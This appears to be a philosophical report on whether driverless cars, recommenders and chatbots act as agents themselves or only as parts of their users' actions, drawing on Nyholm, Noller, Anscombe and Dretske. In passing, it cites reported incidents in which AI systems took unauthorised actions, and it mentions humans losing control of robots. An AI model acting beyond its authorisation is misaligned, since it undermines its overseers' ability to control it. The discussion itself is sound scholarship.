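# Whether AI systems are agents on their own or only as parts of what their users do

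## What is meant by an agent, an action and a user's initiative

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, not just something that moves or has effects. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are agents, and the question has become more practical as machines have begun to drive passengers across cities and select what people watch. In such cases, the machine can be described either as acting itself or as part of how a person acts, much as a bicycle is part of how someone gets to work.

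One argument for the second description is that a machine's behaviour makes sense as action only if a human user initiated it, so the machine alone should not be called an agent. No single canonical text states the argument in this form. It draws mainly on two philosophers whose views differ. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, attributes more agency to machines than this argument allows. He argued that driverless cars and military robots do exercise agency, though in collaboration with the humans who start and supervise them. Noller, in *Extended human agency*, treats AI as an extension of human agency and holds that neither "subject" nor "object" is an adequate category for it.

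### A car and a recommender

Suppose a passenger gets into a driverless car and tells it to go to the grocery store, an example Nyholm also uses. In a second case, a viewer opens a video app, and software called a recommender picks the next video.

The car starts with a destination and has to turn it into steering, acceleration and braking. Waymo (2024), which operates driverless taxis, divides this work into perceiving the surroundings, predicting what other road users will do and planning a journey from A to B. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the sensors. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, gives three-dimensional shape, cameras pick up street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed through rain and fog. A stored map covers what rarely changes, which leaves the onboard computer free to process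 what is new, such as a temporary stop sign. In the model described in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one component combines the sensor readings into objects with properties. A slower component, trained on images and text, deals with rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a physically clear lane. A decoder uses the output of both to predict the movements of other road users and generate trajectories for the car. A separate validation layer then checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks those that fail.

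Other designs merge these steps. *Waymo's EMMA* (Hwang, 2025) presented a model that turns camera video and routing text directly into future waypoints. *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* (Understanding AI) reported that Tesla had replaced its older code with a single end-to-end system. In all these designs, the destination comes from outside the system. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), a standard that defines levels of driving automation, reflects this in its definition of the "dynamic driving task", which excludes deciding whether, when and where to travel.

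The recommender has no destination. It has a catalogue, a record of what this viewer and others have watched, and an objective, meaning a quantity to make as large as possible. In a typical design, a fast first step cuts the catalogue down to some hundreds of candidates. A model then estimates how the viewer would respond to each one, and the software combines the estimates into a score. A simple version for a video *v* would be

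score(*v*) = *a* × P(click on *v*) + *b* × E(minutes watched) − *c* × P(complaint),

where P stands for a probability, E for an expected value, and *a*, *b* and *c* for weights that the company chooses. The app plays or displays the highest scorers, records what the viewer does, and feeds the record into later estimates.

The passenger tells the car where to go, and anyone can check whether it got there. The viewer may want to relax or to learn how to mend a tap, but the app may have no information about that goal and uses expected viewing time in its place. Because the argument depends on the user's goal, a conclusion that holds for the car may not hold for the app.

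### Three senses of "agent"

In *Action*, Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum begin with a fire that burns a log. The fire is active and the log passive, but the fire does not act in the way ants do when they build a nest. A long philosophical tradition holds that ants, in turn, do not act in the way a person does when going to the store. Much of the dispute about machines arises because people shift between these senses of "agent".

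The engineering definition of an agent is broad. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, takes it from the textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, for whom an agent implements a function from sequences of percepts to actions. If *p*₁, …, *p*ₜ are the inputs up to time *t*, the agent is whatever produces the output *a*ₜ = *f*(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ). This definition covers a thermostat, the car, whose percepts are sensor readings and whose actions are control commands, and the recommender, which takes in clicks and outputs videos.

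This makes the passenger part of the environment, and the request for the grocery store one more input, like the radar signal. Engineers have good reasons to draw the boundary around the car, since the car is the part they have to build. But they draw it without first asking whether the passenger belongs inside, so their calling the car an agent is not evidence against the view that passenger and car act as one.

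The minimal philosophical sense of agency requires a goal and some flexibility in pursuing it. Nyholm illustrates it with a robot, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, that moves about a room until it finds an object of a certain shape, then puts it in a bucket. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) used a similar robot, which stands fallen glasses and bottles upright on a table, to explain what such a machine has and a sunflower lacks. The sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, so it would count as an agent if serving a purpose were enough, which Pettit finds implausible. The robot has to reach its goal with objects of different sizes and shapes, at different distances, so it must register the details of each situation, and the resulting internal state must shape what it does next. Pettit describes this in terms of desire and belief, but he allows the representations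 to be of any kind, so these terms commit him to little about whether the robot has a mind. The robot can also fail, by misjudging a bottle's position in odd lighting or by knocking a glass to the floor.

By this standard the car is an agent. It keeps to one destination despite detours, pedestrians and rain, and it uses a model of its surroundings to guide each change of course. Nyholm agrees, and ranks this kind of agency as the least advanced. The recommender is harder to classify. It keeps one objective across millions of viewers and changes its selection when a viewer skips a video, which looks like flexibility, but it only ever puts a list in order. Pettit requires variations "more significant, intuitively" than those the sunflower copes with, and intuition may not settle this case.

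Not everyone would count the car as an agent. The *Agency* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rival minimal account by Barandiaran and colleagues, on which an agent is a unified thing, distinct from its environment, that regulates its interactions with that environment according to a goal or norm. They tie this to metabolism, the way an organism keeps itself in existence. On this account, bacteria count as agents even though they may represent nothing. Present-day robots represent a great deal but do not count, though they do on Pettit's account. Anyone who claims that a machine is an agent "in the minimal sense" therefore needs to specify whose account they mean.

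Most philosophers of action use "agent" in the demanding sense, in which an agent is something that can act intentionally. Acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum give the example of Larry, who went to Gus the Barber because he wanted a haircut and believed he could get one there. The haircut was his end, and his belief connected that end with the trip. An action can also have unintended effects that count as things the agent did. If someone turns on a light and this alerts a burglar, the person has alerted the burglar without meaning to, because they turned on the light intentionally.

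A self-driving car on its way to the grocery store stores a destination and a map, which look rather like a desire and a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of deciding whether the likeness is close enough to say that the car goes there for a reason. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett hold that it is right to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so successfully predicts behaviour, and on that test nothing obvious prevents machines from being intentional agents. Realists also require the system to contain the right internal states, with the right contents. It is far from obvious whether a route planner contains them, and realists disagree among themselves about what would count.

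Spiegel describes the philosophical sense even more strictly, as requiring an agent to set its own goals and deliberate about them. This goes beyond the standard account, whose defenders deny that every intentional action needs conscious deliberation, since people also act out of habit, as when driving a familiar road. Including "self-set goals" in the definition of an agent also rules out the car by stipulation, even though the two sides of the argument about users disagree about whether a machine must choose its own goals in order to act.

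In this report, an action is behaviour that someone can explain by the purpose of doing it and not only by its causes, an idea that owes much to Elizabeth Anscombe. For example, we can explain why a car slowed down by the pressure in its brake lines or by the purpose of letting a cyclist pass. The second explanation leaves open whose purpose that was.

### Responsibility, consciousness and autonomy

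People often ask about a machine's agency because they want to know something else, usually whom to blame. But something can act without being responsible in the way an adult is. Nyholm observes that a small child can cross a room to get its toys and can follow its parents' rules, but most likely cannot yet argue for or against what it does, as a responsible adult can. Dennett allows for the same combination when he treats being an intentional system as necessary but not sufficient for being a moral agent. People can also assign blame without first settling whether the machine is an agent. Nyholm imagines a dangerous piece of equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm. Whoever knowingly switches it on can be responsible for the harm, although nobody could have predicted its movements and nobody would call it an agent. Even if a self-driving car were shown not to be an agent, it would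 still be an open question whether the passenger, the owner or the manufacturer should answer for a crash.

A robot could meet Pettit's conditions for agency, which concern goals, representations and flexible behaviour, without being conscious. Spiegel finds no evidence so far that any AI system has a first-person perspective. If this is right, it bears on whether such systems can suffer. It would bear on whether they are agents only given a separate argument that real beliefs or intentions need a conscious subject. Consciousness also does not guarantee the ability to act physically, since a paralysed person may be fully conscious but unable to move a finger.

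"Autonomy" causes the most confusion because engineers and philosophers use it for nearly unrelated things. Spiegel explains that in AI, an autonomous system is one that functions properly without direct human intervention. In philosophy, the word keeps the sense of its Greek root *nomos*, law, and an autonomous being can set the rules of its own conduct. Some engineers dislike the word because it can suggest that a vehicle has something like self-governance. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), a trade magazine, reported that J3016 lists "autonomous" as a deprecated term for this reason. Waymo still uses the word, and counts more than 200 million "fully autonomous" miles. Those miles are evidence that the car can drive itself, but they don't show who decided to make the trip.

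### Starting an activity, and saying who acts

The user is the person for whose purpose the system is running at the time, here the passenger or the viewer. The initiator is the party whose goal starts an activity and gives it its point. These definitions allow the user and the initiator to be different parties. The passenger going to the grocery store seems to be both, but it is less clear that the app's viewer is.

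Initiation has another meaning in the philosophy of action, and the two are easily confused. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is widely agreed that agency involves the agent initiating action. On the standard theory, this means that the agent's own intentions, or beliefs and desires, cause the movement. Opponents believe in a basic power to begin an action, which an agent can use even for no reason. Both views concern what sets off a particular piece of behaviour. A passenger in a self-driving car initiates the trip, but nothing the passenger does sets off the car's swerve around a cyclist ten minutes later. Someone can therefore accept that the passenger started the activity and still hold that the car initiated the swerve. The argument that a machine initiates nothing because its user began the activity needs a further premise about how the parts of an activity depend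 on the whole.

Practices are one possible source of that premise. A practice is a shared, recurring way of doing something that has a recognised point, such as shopping or choosing what to watch. A car that stops outside a store has completed a route. An observer who knows about shopping can also see why someone would want it to stop there, and that knowledge is about people and their need to buy food.

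To ascribe agency to something is to describe it as acting. People do this readily. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers a film of moving geometric shapes, and the viewers described the shapes as though they had desires and intentions. So the fact that such a description comes naturally is only weak support for it. The description is fitting when it identifies the right thing as the one that acts. When someone writes a letter by hand, for example, the author is the person, even though the hand moves the pen.

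The question whether AI systems are agents on their own divides into three. Is the system an agent, in a stated sense? If so, is it independent, or does it act only together with someone? And is it fitting to call the machine, taken alone, an agent? Nyholm holds that the driverless car is an agent but not an independent one. These two answers are compatible, but they do not settle whether it is fitting to call the car alone an agent. A human taxi driver also takes the destination from the passenger and would not have made the trip otherwise, yet people readily say that the driver acts. The passenger's choice of destination is therefore not enough reason to deny that the driverless car is an agent, unless there is some further difference between the car and the taxi driver.

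## The argument that a machine acts only as part of what its user does

The argument about users looks for the difference between a driverless car and a taxi driver in where the point of the behaviour comes from. It has four premises:

1. Behaviour is action only if it is intelligible as done for a point.
2. An AI system's behaviour has a point only through a goal that a human sets in starting it.
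3. That human is the user.
4. It is fitting to ascribe agency to whatever the point belongs to, which here is the whole activity and not the machine within it.

The conclusion is that the machine, taken alone, is not an agent. It acts only as part of what its user does.

This argument is a reconstruction, and the closest published version is Figà-Talamanca's in *From AI to Octopi and Back*. He holds that we can understand the behaviour of AI systems as action only if we bring in the user and "take the user to be initiator of the behavior in question". He applies this to a self-driving car and to a recommender, but he doesn't separate the premises, and his main target is narrower, a set of criteria by which the philosophers Floridi and Sanders count some software as an agent. Separating the premises shows that Nyholm and Noller each accept some of them but not others.

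If the car stops outside the grocery store, premise 1 implies that the stop is an action only if it has a point. The point is that someone needs groceries, and according to premises 2 and 3, it comes from the passenger, who gave the destination. But the taxi driver also stops there because the passenger needs groceries. The driver may also want to earn the fare, but a neighbour driving the passenger as a favour may aim only to get the passenger to the store, and the neighbour still acts. The first three premises therefore show at most that the stop has a point because of the passenger. Someone could accept all three and still say that the car acts. Premise 4 rules this out because it assigns the action to whoever gives it its point, so most of the disagreement ought to be about premise 4.

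Premise 3 also needs more support. It is easy to accept for the passenger but harder to accept for the viewer of a video app, because the company behind the app chose the quantity that the recommender maximises, and the viewer may never have heard of it. Nor does a user have to be human in engineers' use of the term. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a system's user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI". In its example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot calls on a second system with specialised medical knowledge. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the second system's user. Keeping premise 3 in such cases requires tracing the requests back to the person who made the first one.

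### Nyholm's car and the child with a rake

Nyholm wrote his paper in response to two crashes in 2016. In February, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. In May, a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, collided with a truck that its sensors had not detected, and Tesla insisted that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Some philosophers feared that such machines would cause harms for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. Sparrow had argued this about military robots, on the grounds that the programmers cannot fully predict or control what the robot does, the commander's orders do not fully determine it, and punishing the robot makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Nyholm replied that this fear depends on seeing the robot as acting independently, and he examined whether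 it does.

Nyholm begins with what different agents are able to do. Another approach, which he associates with Anscombe and Donald Davidson, would be to ask under which descriptions a robot's behaviour is intentional, or for what reasons it acts. He does not object in principle to that approach, but he thinks functions are a better place to start with machines. Premise 1 of the reconstruction belongs to the approach he sets aside.

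Nyholm distinguishes four levels of agency, each of which an agent may have only within a limited domain, such as traffic. An agent with basic agency pursues a goal based on how it represents its surroundings, as Pettit's robot does. Principled agency adds rules that limit how the agent may pursue the goal, as when players try to score within the rules of a game. Supervised and deferential agency adds an authority, such as a referee, who can stop the agent or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism of what it does, and can either change course or defend its actions by citing principles that others could accept. He points out that this puts agents on a more equal footing, since they owe each other justifications and can't simply give each other orders.

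The car reaches the third level, since it keeps to the traffic rules and either the person inside or the engineers who monitor and update it can step in. It cannot discuss the reasons for and against what it does, so it is not a responsible agent. At the end of the paper Nyholm compares the car with a small child and an adult:

| | Driverless car | Small child | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
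| Principled agency | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised and deferential agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, but can also act without supervision |
| Responsible agency | No | No | Yes |
| Can act individually | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can act in collaboration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can be the responsible authority in a collaboration | No | No | Yes |

The car and the child differ only in whether they can act individually. In Nyholm's example, a child might play with its toys because it wants to, while its parents watch, or rake leaves because a parent told it to, while that parent makes sure it rakes them properly. The parents supervise the child in both cases, so supervision cannot distinguish them. The cases differ in who started the activity and whose goal it serves. Nyholm calls the playing individual agency and the raking collaborative agency, even if the child does most of the raking.

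On this view, the car is always in the position of the child with the rake. The traveller chooses to go to the grocery store, while designers and lawmakers set the goals for safety and traffic rules. Köhler, who replies to Nyholm in *Instrumental Robots*, summarises this view as the claim that the machines act together with the humans who supervise them.

The comparison is good evidence that the car's agency depends on other people, but poor evidence that the car has no agency, because a child raking leaves is plainly an agent. Nyholm makes a similar point with an example in which an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, and the child holds the gun. Nyholm holds the adult responsible but still counts two agents. If acting on someone else's goal prevented something from being an agent, the adult would be the only agent in the robbery.

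The child, however, could drop the rake and go off to play, whereas the car never sets its own destination. A defender of the four premises might say that an agent must be able to set some of its own goals, even if it did not set the one it is pursuing now. That would also distinguish the car from the taxi driver, who can drive home after the shift. Nyholm instead treats the car's inability to act individually as a limit on what kind of agent it is.

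He also does not settle on the user as the human who matters. If someone owns a car that the manufacturer monitors and updates, he suggests that the traveller sets the goal and the company determines how the car pursues it, so the car collaborates with both. A military robot similarly works towards goals set by its commanding officers, and engineers may alter it to suit them. He leaves open which of these people bears the most responsibility and lists questions to answer in each case, such as who can stop the car, whose preferences about driving style it follows and who understands how it works.

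Nyholm also restricts his analysis to systems that people can control, at least indirectly, and can stop or update. He concedes that humans could lose control of advanced robots, that it would then make no sense to see those robots as collaborators, and that genuine responsibility gaps could appear. He says such cases need a separate framework, which he does not offer. His thesis is partly a recommendation about design, since he thinks people should want cars and weapons to collaborate under human authority. He allows that a more independent kind of agency could be desirable in a robot companion.

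Nyholm's view differs from the four-premise argument because he requires supervision as well as a human start. Suppose a user gives a system a task and then finds that nobody can stop the system. By premises 2 to 4, it is still acting as part of what the user does, because it got its goal from the user. For Nyholm, it would no longer be collaborating with anyone. The cases he set aside have since become more pressing. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, cites security incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI systems took unauthorised actions, and observes that nobody has ascribed these actions to the companies or to individual developers.

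### Noller's extension of human action

People can use AI to translate a text with DeepL, generate a picture with Dall-E, or detect a disease with image recognition. Noller argues that these uses share a "teleological structure", meaning that each involves a purpose someone wants to achieve. He takes actions to be what achieves purposes, and he describes AI as extending human action because its two main ingredients, algorithms and data, come from people. An algorithm is a method for accomplishing a purpose that is already given. The data consist largely of language and other human products, which carry their makers' intentions. Someone who publishes a text on the internet may be helping to train an AI system without thinking about it.

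Noller calls the result an "extension relation" and contrasts it with four relations between people and technology described by the philosopher Don Ihde. Glasses become part of how a person sees. A thermometer gives a reading that someone has to interpret. People encounter some devices as something other than themselves, and other devices run unnoticed in the background. Noller thinks AI is closest to the glasses, but that the comparison fails because glasses are a finished object, while people are involved in how AI works, for instance by supplying its data. He therefore rejects both the view that AI is just a tool and the view that it is like a human being.

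Noller supports the four-premise argument most clearly in his conclusion, where he writes that AI performance "requires a teleological initiation that it receives from outside", from autonomous human beings. This is close to premise 2. He does not discuss cars, so applying the idea to them goes beyond his text, but the passenger's trip seems to fit. The car's software can calculate a route to any address on its map, and this trip has a point because the passenger wants to buy food. The fit is less exact once the car is moving. Someone who asks for a translation receives it and can then decide what to do with it, whereas a car pulls out in front of other people without first giving the passenger anything to decide about.

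Noller gives less support to the other premises. He says the initiation comes from "human individuals and collectives", which might include a hospital that adopts a diagnostic system as well as the doctor who uses it on a given day. He does not single out one of these, as premise 3 does. He also says that once we understand AI as part of everyday life, the question of whether it is a subject or an actor no longer primarily arises. This sets the question aside without answering no, so it does not support premise 4.

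He says that we can call something intelligent if it achieves a purpose. He distinguishes "heteronomous" intelligence, whose purpose comes from something else, from "autonomous" intelligence, which sets its own purpose, but both count as intelligence. If agency works the same way, then on his own terms a system with an assigned goal is an agent, though a heteronomous one. Nyholm says much the same about the car.

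A later paper, Noller's *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction* (2025), makes premise 2 harder to state. Noller still holds that AI depends on purposes set by humans, but he adds that recommenders and language models introduce new orientations, such as filtering and ranking, which guide what people do. Someone may open a video app with no particular film in mind and, after a few suggestions, want to watch a documentary about volcanoes. The viewer began the session, so the ranking may still have had a point only because a human wanted something. But the ranking helped produce the more specific purpose of seeing that documentary. An ordinary car does not shape its driver's purpose in this way on a trip to the grocery store.

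### The weak conclusion and the strong conclusion

Nyholm argues only that the machine is a dependent agent, one that acts on goals others give it. This is easy to confuse with the stronger conclusion that the machine, taken alone, is not an agent at all. His comparison with the child counts against the stronger conclusion.

The weak conclusion also has recent support. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as seven capacities that come in degrees: representing one's surroundings, pursuing goals, estimating the value of options, choosing among them, planning, learning from the results, and doing all of this more or less independently. They see little reason to deny that even a robot vacuum cleaner has some claim to be an agent if it learns the layout of a room and switches itself on when there is dust. In an autonomous vehicle, they note, the passenger specifies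 the destination, and the vehicle is free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. They think this limits the agency of present systems but doesn't rule it out. They also think this arrangement makes the vehicle useful, since a driverless taxi would be very inefficient if the rider had to specify every manoeuvre.

*Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* takes a position between the two conclusions, with van Lier extending Nyholm's idea to systems such as ChatGPT. ChatGPT produces no text without a prompt, and no meaningful text without the right prompts and corrections. Van Lier infers that the user and the system produce the text together, as a single "collaborative agent" with a human component and a machine component. Nyholm's bank robbery involves two agents who work together, whereas van Lier describes one agent with two parts and calls the language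 model an agent in the sense that it is one of those parts. But being part of an agent doesn't settle whether something is an agent itself, since a committee member is an agent and a hand is not. Van Lier's argument, made in 2023, also depends on how closely people guided chatbots at the time, so it is weaker for a system that works for hours on a single request.

The step from dependence to the strong conclusion requires a reason to think that agency belongs to whatever has the goal as its own. Premise 4 is meant to provide that reason, and Figà-Talamanca defends something like it with the example of an octopus's tentacle. About three fifths of an octopus's nervous system is in its tentacles. When an octopus fetches food, the tentacle has to bend at the right point to bring the food to the mouth, and in the experiments he cites, the tentacle's own nerves determined where it bent. A severed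 tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca argues that the tentacle therefore meets Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for an artificial agent, which are that it interacts with its surroundings, can operate without outside control, and adapts its behaviour.

Yet he thinks it would be a mistake to call the tentacle an agent. If a severed tentacle picked up food and bent exactly as it would have on the animal, an observer could not say that it was fetching the food, since fetching means bringing food to the mouth, and there is no mouth. The same movement might be an inspection or a meaningless twitch. Similarly, he says, a self-driving car's software is driving only insofar as a user has decided where to go, and is otherwise processing information about routes.

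He says the tentacle lacks "functional unity", which something has if it both generates its own goals and pursues them. The tentacle pursues goals but does not generate any. The octopus's brain can arguably generate goals but doesn't carry them out, so he denies that it is an agent either and counts only the whole octopus as one. Likewise, because the car's goals come from programmers or users, he rejects Nyholm's view that it has a basic kind of agency. Following Popa, he adds that present AI systems fail to meet Barandiaran's minimal account of agency for the same reason.

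The example shows that something can meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria without obviously being an agent. It is less clear that it supports premise 4, because a passenger is unlike an octopus's brain. The brain needs the tentacles to act on the world, while the passenger was an agent before getting into the car and could have walked to the store. The passenger alone meets the standard of functional unity. The car would then be what Figà-Talamanca calls a scaffold, a piece of the environment that an agent uses for some purpose. This differs from saying that agency belongs to the whole activity, which still needs someone or something to carry it out. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle contest the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. That is a reason to look beyond the machine, but it does not settle whether the passenger acts with the help of the car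 or the two act together.

A stricter definition of agency leads to the strong conclusion more directly. Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, says that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, an alternative one could have taken, a moment of conscious decision and ultimately responsibility. He denies that AI systems have agency, since their purposes come from outside and their outputs result from design decisions. His claim that they have no internal representation is hard to reconcile with a car that maintains a model of the road around it. His conditions would also exclude Nyholm's small child, who is not yet responsible. And they make the user irrelevant, because a system that fails them does so regardless of who started it. Rehak assigns responsibility to the companies and authorities that build or deploy the systems for their own purposes.

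The four-premise argument is more interesting because it tries to reach the strong conclusion without such a demanding definition. The problem is that the behaviour of undoubted agents also depends on a larger whole for its purpose. Figà-Talamanca considers a ship's crew in which one sailor steers and another makes calculations. Nobody can fully understand what either is doing without knowing about navigation. He replies that we can still describe each sailor's behaviour, taken in isolation, as intentional, but that we can't do this with a compass. He thinks AI systems are like the compass in this respect. Whether a driverless car is too depends on whether we can understand its braking for a cyclist as purposeful without referring to the passenger.

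## When behaviour can be understood as action

The idea behind premise 1, that an action must be understandable as done for a purpose, goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Anscombe wrote about people and occasionally about cats and dogs, so applying her account to a driverless car takes some work. When applied this way, it supports the argument about users less than one might expect.

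### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Suppose a man is moving the handle of a pump up and down. There are many true descriptions of what he is doing. *Human action* (Aucouturier, 2022) discusses Anscombe's examples, which include that he is earning wages, wearing away the soles of his shoes, and casting a shadow on a rockery with his arm. To find the descriptions under which he is acting intentionally, Anscombe asks "Why?" in the sense that calls for a reason. If someone asks the man why he is moving the handle, he can answer that he is pumping water. If they ask why he is casting the shadow, he will probably reply that he hadn't noticed it. For Anscombe, that reply means the question doesn't apply, so he is not casting the shadow intentionally.

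The answers also put the descriptions in order. In Anscombe's story, a man pumps water that he knows someone else has poisoned. He moves his arm to work the pump, works the pump to fill a house's water tank, and fills the tank to poison the people who live there. Anscombe held that this is one action with four descriptions, each of which gives the means to the next.

Nothing in the movement of a man's muscles marks it as an action. Anscombe compared this with writing. People can ask what a chalk mark says only because they already treat it as a word, and a closer look at the chalk would not help. Describing an action can also take much social knowledge. A man may pay his gas bill just by handing two pieces of paper to a girl, and a child can report that he is paying the bill only if the child has learned about bills. Codognato and Dozzi (2024), in *Anscombe and Practices*, attribute to Anscombe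 the general view that actions, like words, get their meaning from the practices around them.

If premise 1 means that every action has a point, it goes further than Anscombe did. She accepted that someone can act for no particular reason, but claimed that people would have no concept of intentional action if they never gave reasons for what they did. The premise is more plausible if it requires only that it makes sense to ask "Why?" about the behaviour, whether or not there is an answer.

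The one who acts doesn't have to be able to give the answer either. Aucouturier points out that the question also applies to animals. A cat sits by a mousehole because it is waiting for a mouse, and people know this from what the cat does. Anscombe held that people normally know what they are doing without observing themselves, and a driverless car may have no such knowledge. But anyone who made that knowledge a condition of all action would have to explain whether cats have it.

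### Asking "Why?" about the car and the recommender

Anscombe's method gives the following order for the passenger's trip to the grocery store:

| Description | Answer to "Why?" | Must the answer mention the passenger? |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the wheel | To change lane | No |
| Changing lane | To make the turn that leads to the shop | No, only the destination |
| Driving to the shop | Because the passenger wants to buy food | Yes |
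| Buying food | To have something for dinner | Yes, and it is the passenger who buys it |

The map and the stored address are enough to explain why the car turns its wheel and changes lane. They can't explain why it is going to the shop and not to the cinema, because for the software both are just addresses. The last step, buying the food, is also done by the passenger and not the car, whereas in Anscombe's story the same man moves his arm, works the pump, fills the tank and poisons the household.

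A defender of the argument about users could say that this is only a break in the grammar. There is one action, the passenger's, and the car's movements are a lower-level part of it, as the arm's movements are in the pump story. Anscombe's test counts against this. A passenger who is asked why they are changing lane may say that they hadn't noticed, which is the reply the man at the pump gave about his shadow. By this test the passenger is intentionally going to the shop but not intentionally changing lane. People do say that someone built a house when builders did the work, even if the owner didn't know about each brick, but they don't mean that the bricklayers did nothing.

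Asking the same questions about the recommender produces a different order. Suppose a viewer opens the app and a documentary about volcanoes appears at the top. It is there because it had the highest score, and it had the highest score because the model predicted that this viewer would watch it for a long time. The company uses that prediction because it wants people to stay on the app. The explanation refers to the viewer's predicted behaviour but not to anything the viewer wants.

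The viewer's own actions form a separate order. The viewer presses play to see the documentary, and watches it to relax. Both orders include the same video, but the company's interest in viewing time is not a means to the viewer's relaxing, even if one often leads to the other. If the viewer had instead typed "how to mend a dripping tap", an explanation of the choice of video would start with the viewer's wanting to mend a tap. So an explanation of a recommendation may have to start with the user's purpose, or may not need to mention it at all, depending on how the user approached the app.

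### Calculators, wild ducks and practices

The best-known argument that a machine does nothing apart from its users comes from the philosopher Fred Dretske, who denied in *Machines and the mental* (1985) that computers even add. On this view, people add with calculators, much as they write with pens. Someone who types 2 + 9 and reads 11 takes the marks to stand for numbers, but in the calculator they are only states of a circuit. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning* (1986), Dretske generalised the point, holding that symbols are information only if they have "a relevance for the entity manipulating them".

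Dretske holds that a computer's symbols lack a causal connection to what they stand for. A person's belief that dogs are animals has some link to the sight and sound of dogs, but a line of stored code about dogs has none. Hauser and Rapaport (2005) debate this view in *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* Hauser replies that if Dretske were right, Helen Keller, who could neither see nor hear, would have meant little by most of the words in her books. He adds that a causal condition is hard to apply to arithmetic because nobody perceives numbers. If being able to count things is enough to meet the condition, he argues, his calculator meets it because it can count key presses.

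Hauser's rule is that any standard that excludes calculators must apply to people too. He thinks that a calculator following the same procedure as a person adding by hand is adding if the person is. The rule is fair, but this conclusion does not follow from it, because two people can go through the same motions and do different things, as when one signs a cheque and the other practises a signature. Rapaport is willing to say that a calculator thinks, but only in a weak and unexciting sense.

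Dretske's causal condition rules out a driverless car less easily than a calculator. The car's software represents a pedestrian because its lidar and cameras have detected one, and the representation changes when the pedestrian moves. If such causal links make a symbol stand for something, the car's symbols meet the condition. They may still lack relevance to the car in a stronger sense, since nothing goes well or badly for it when it hits someone. A philosopher who thinks an agent must have something at stake can deny on that ground that the car is an agent, but that objection isn't about causal links.

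In his remarks on the foundations of mathematics, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a calculating machine that had come into existence by accident. An animal walks over its keys, and the machine displays the product of 25 and 20. Wittgenstein was inclined to say that signs belong to mathematics only if people also use them outside it, for instance to count and measure things. On this view, the machine's display would be a calculation only against the background of a life in which people use signs in these ways.

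Wittgenstein's example supports premise 1, because the same display can be a calculation in one setting and a meaningless pattern in another. But the setting only has to include a community that does arithmetic, not a user who started the particular sum. A supermarket's computer that totals the day's takings at midnight is doing sums in whatever sense an office calculator is, although nobody pressed a key. So the example does not by itself show that a machine's behaviour needs a user.

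Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) has a similar example about people. A young man at a bus stop tells a stranger that the name of the common wild duck is *Histrionicus histrionicus histrionicus*. The stranger understands the sentence but not what the young man is doing. The remark would make sense if he had mistaken the stranger for someone who asked him about ducks in the library yesterday, if his therapist had told him to practise talking to strangers, or if he were a spy using an agreed code. MacIntyre concluded that an action is intelligible only as part of a longer story about someone's intentions and purposes. He also thought that whoever performs an intelligible action can be asked to account for it, a condition that fits people better than cars.

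MacIntyre also has a well-known account of practices, but he uses the word more narrowly than the argument about users needs. For him, a practice is a complex cooperative activity with goods of its own, which people can achieve only by taking part and trying to meet its standards. Chess and farming are practices in this sense, but planting turnips and playing noughts and crosses are not. Shopping probably wouldn't be one either, since people can get groceries without it. The argument about users can therefore draw on his account of intelligible action, but not on his account of practices.

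Wittgenstein's example of the accident also applies to cars. Suppose something exactly like a driverless car came together by chance, rolled through a city and stopped outside a grocery store. Nobody would say that it had taken someone shopping. Suppose it also stopped whenever a person stepped in front of it and set off again once the person had gone. Some philosophers would still deny that it was avoiding people, because nobody designed it to, but this is much harder to deny than that it was on a shopping trip.

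### Predicting machines and giving them degrees of agency

Daniel Dennett's account of goals starts from how people predict behaviour. One can predict what a machine will do from its physics, or by assuming that it will work as designed, but often neither is practical. A person playing chess against a computer can't trace the program's calculations, so they assume that it wants to win and will find good moves. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance. He thought that if these predictions are reliable, there is no further question whether the computer *really* has the goal.

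Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that on the instrumentalist reading of Dennett, someone can predict a machine's behaviour by ascribing mental states to it without believing that it has a mind. Dennett resisted the instrumentalist label and argued that the patterns in behaviour that make these predictions possible are real. On either reading, a pedestrian who reasons that an approaching self-driving car has detected her and will try not to hit her ascribes a goal to it. Her prediction is usually right, and she can make it without knowing anything about the passenger.

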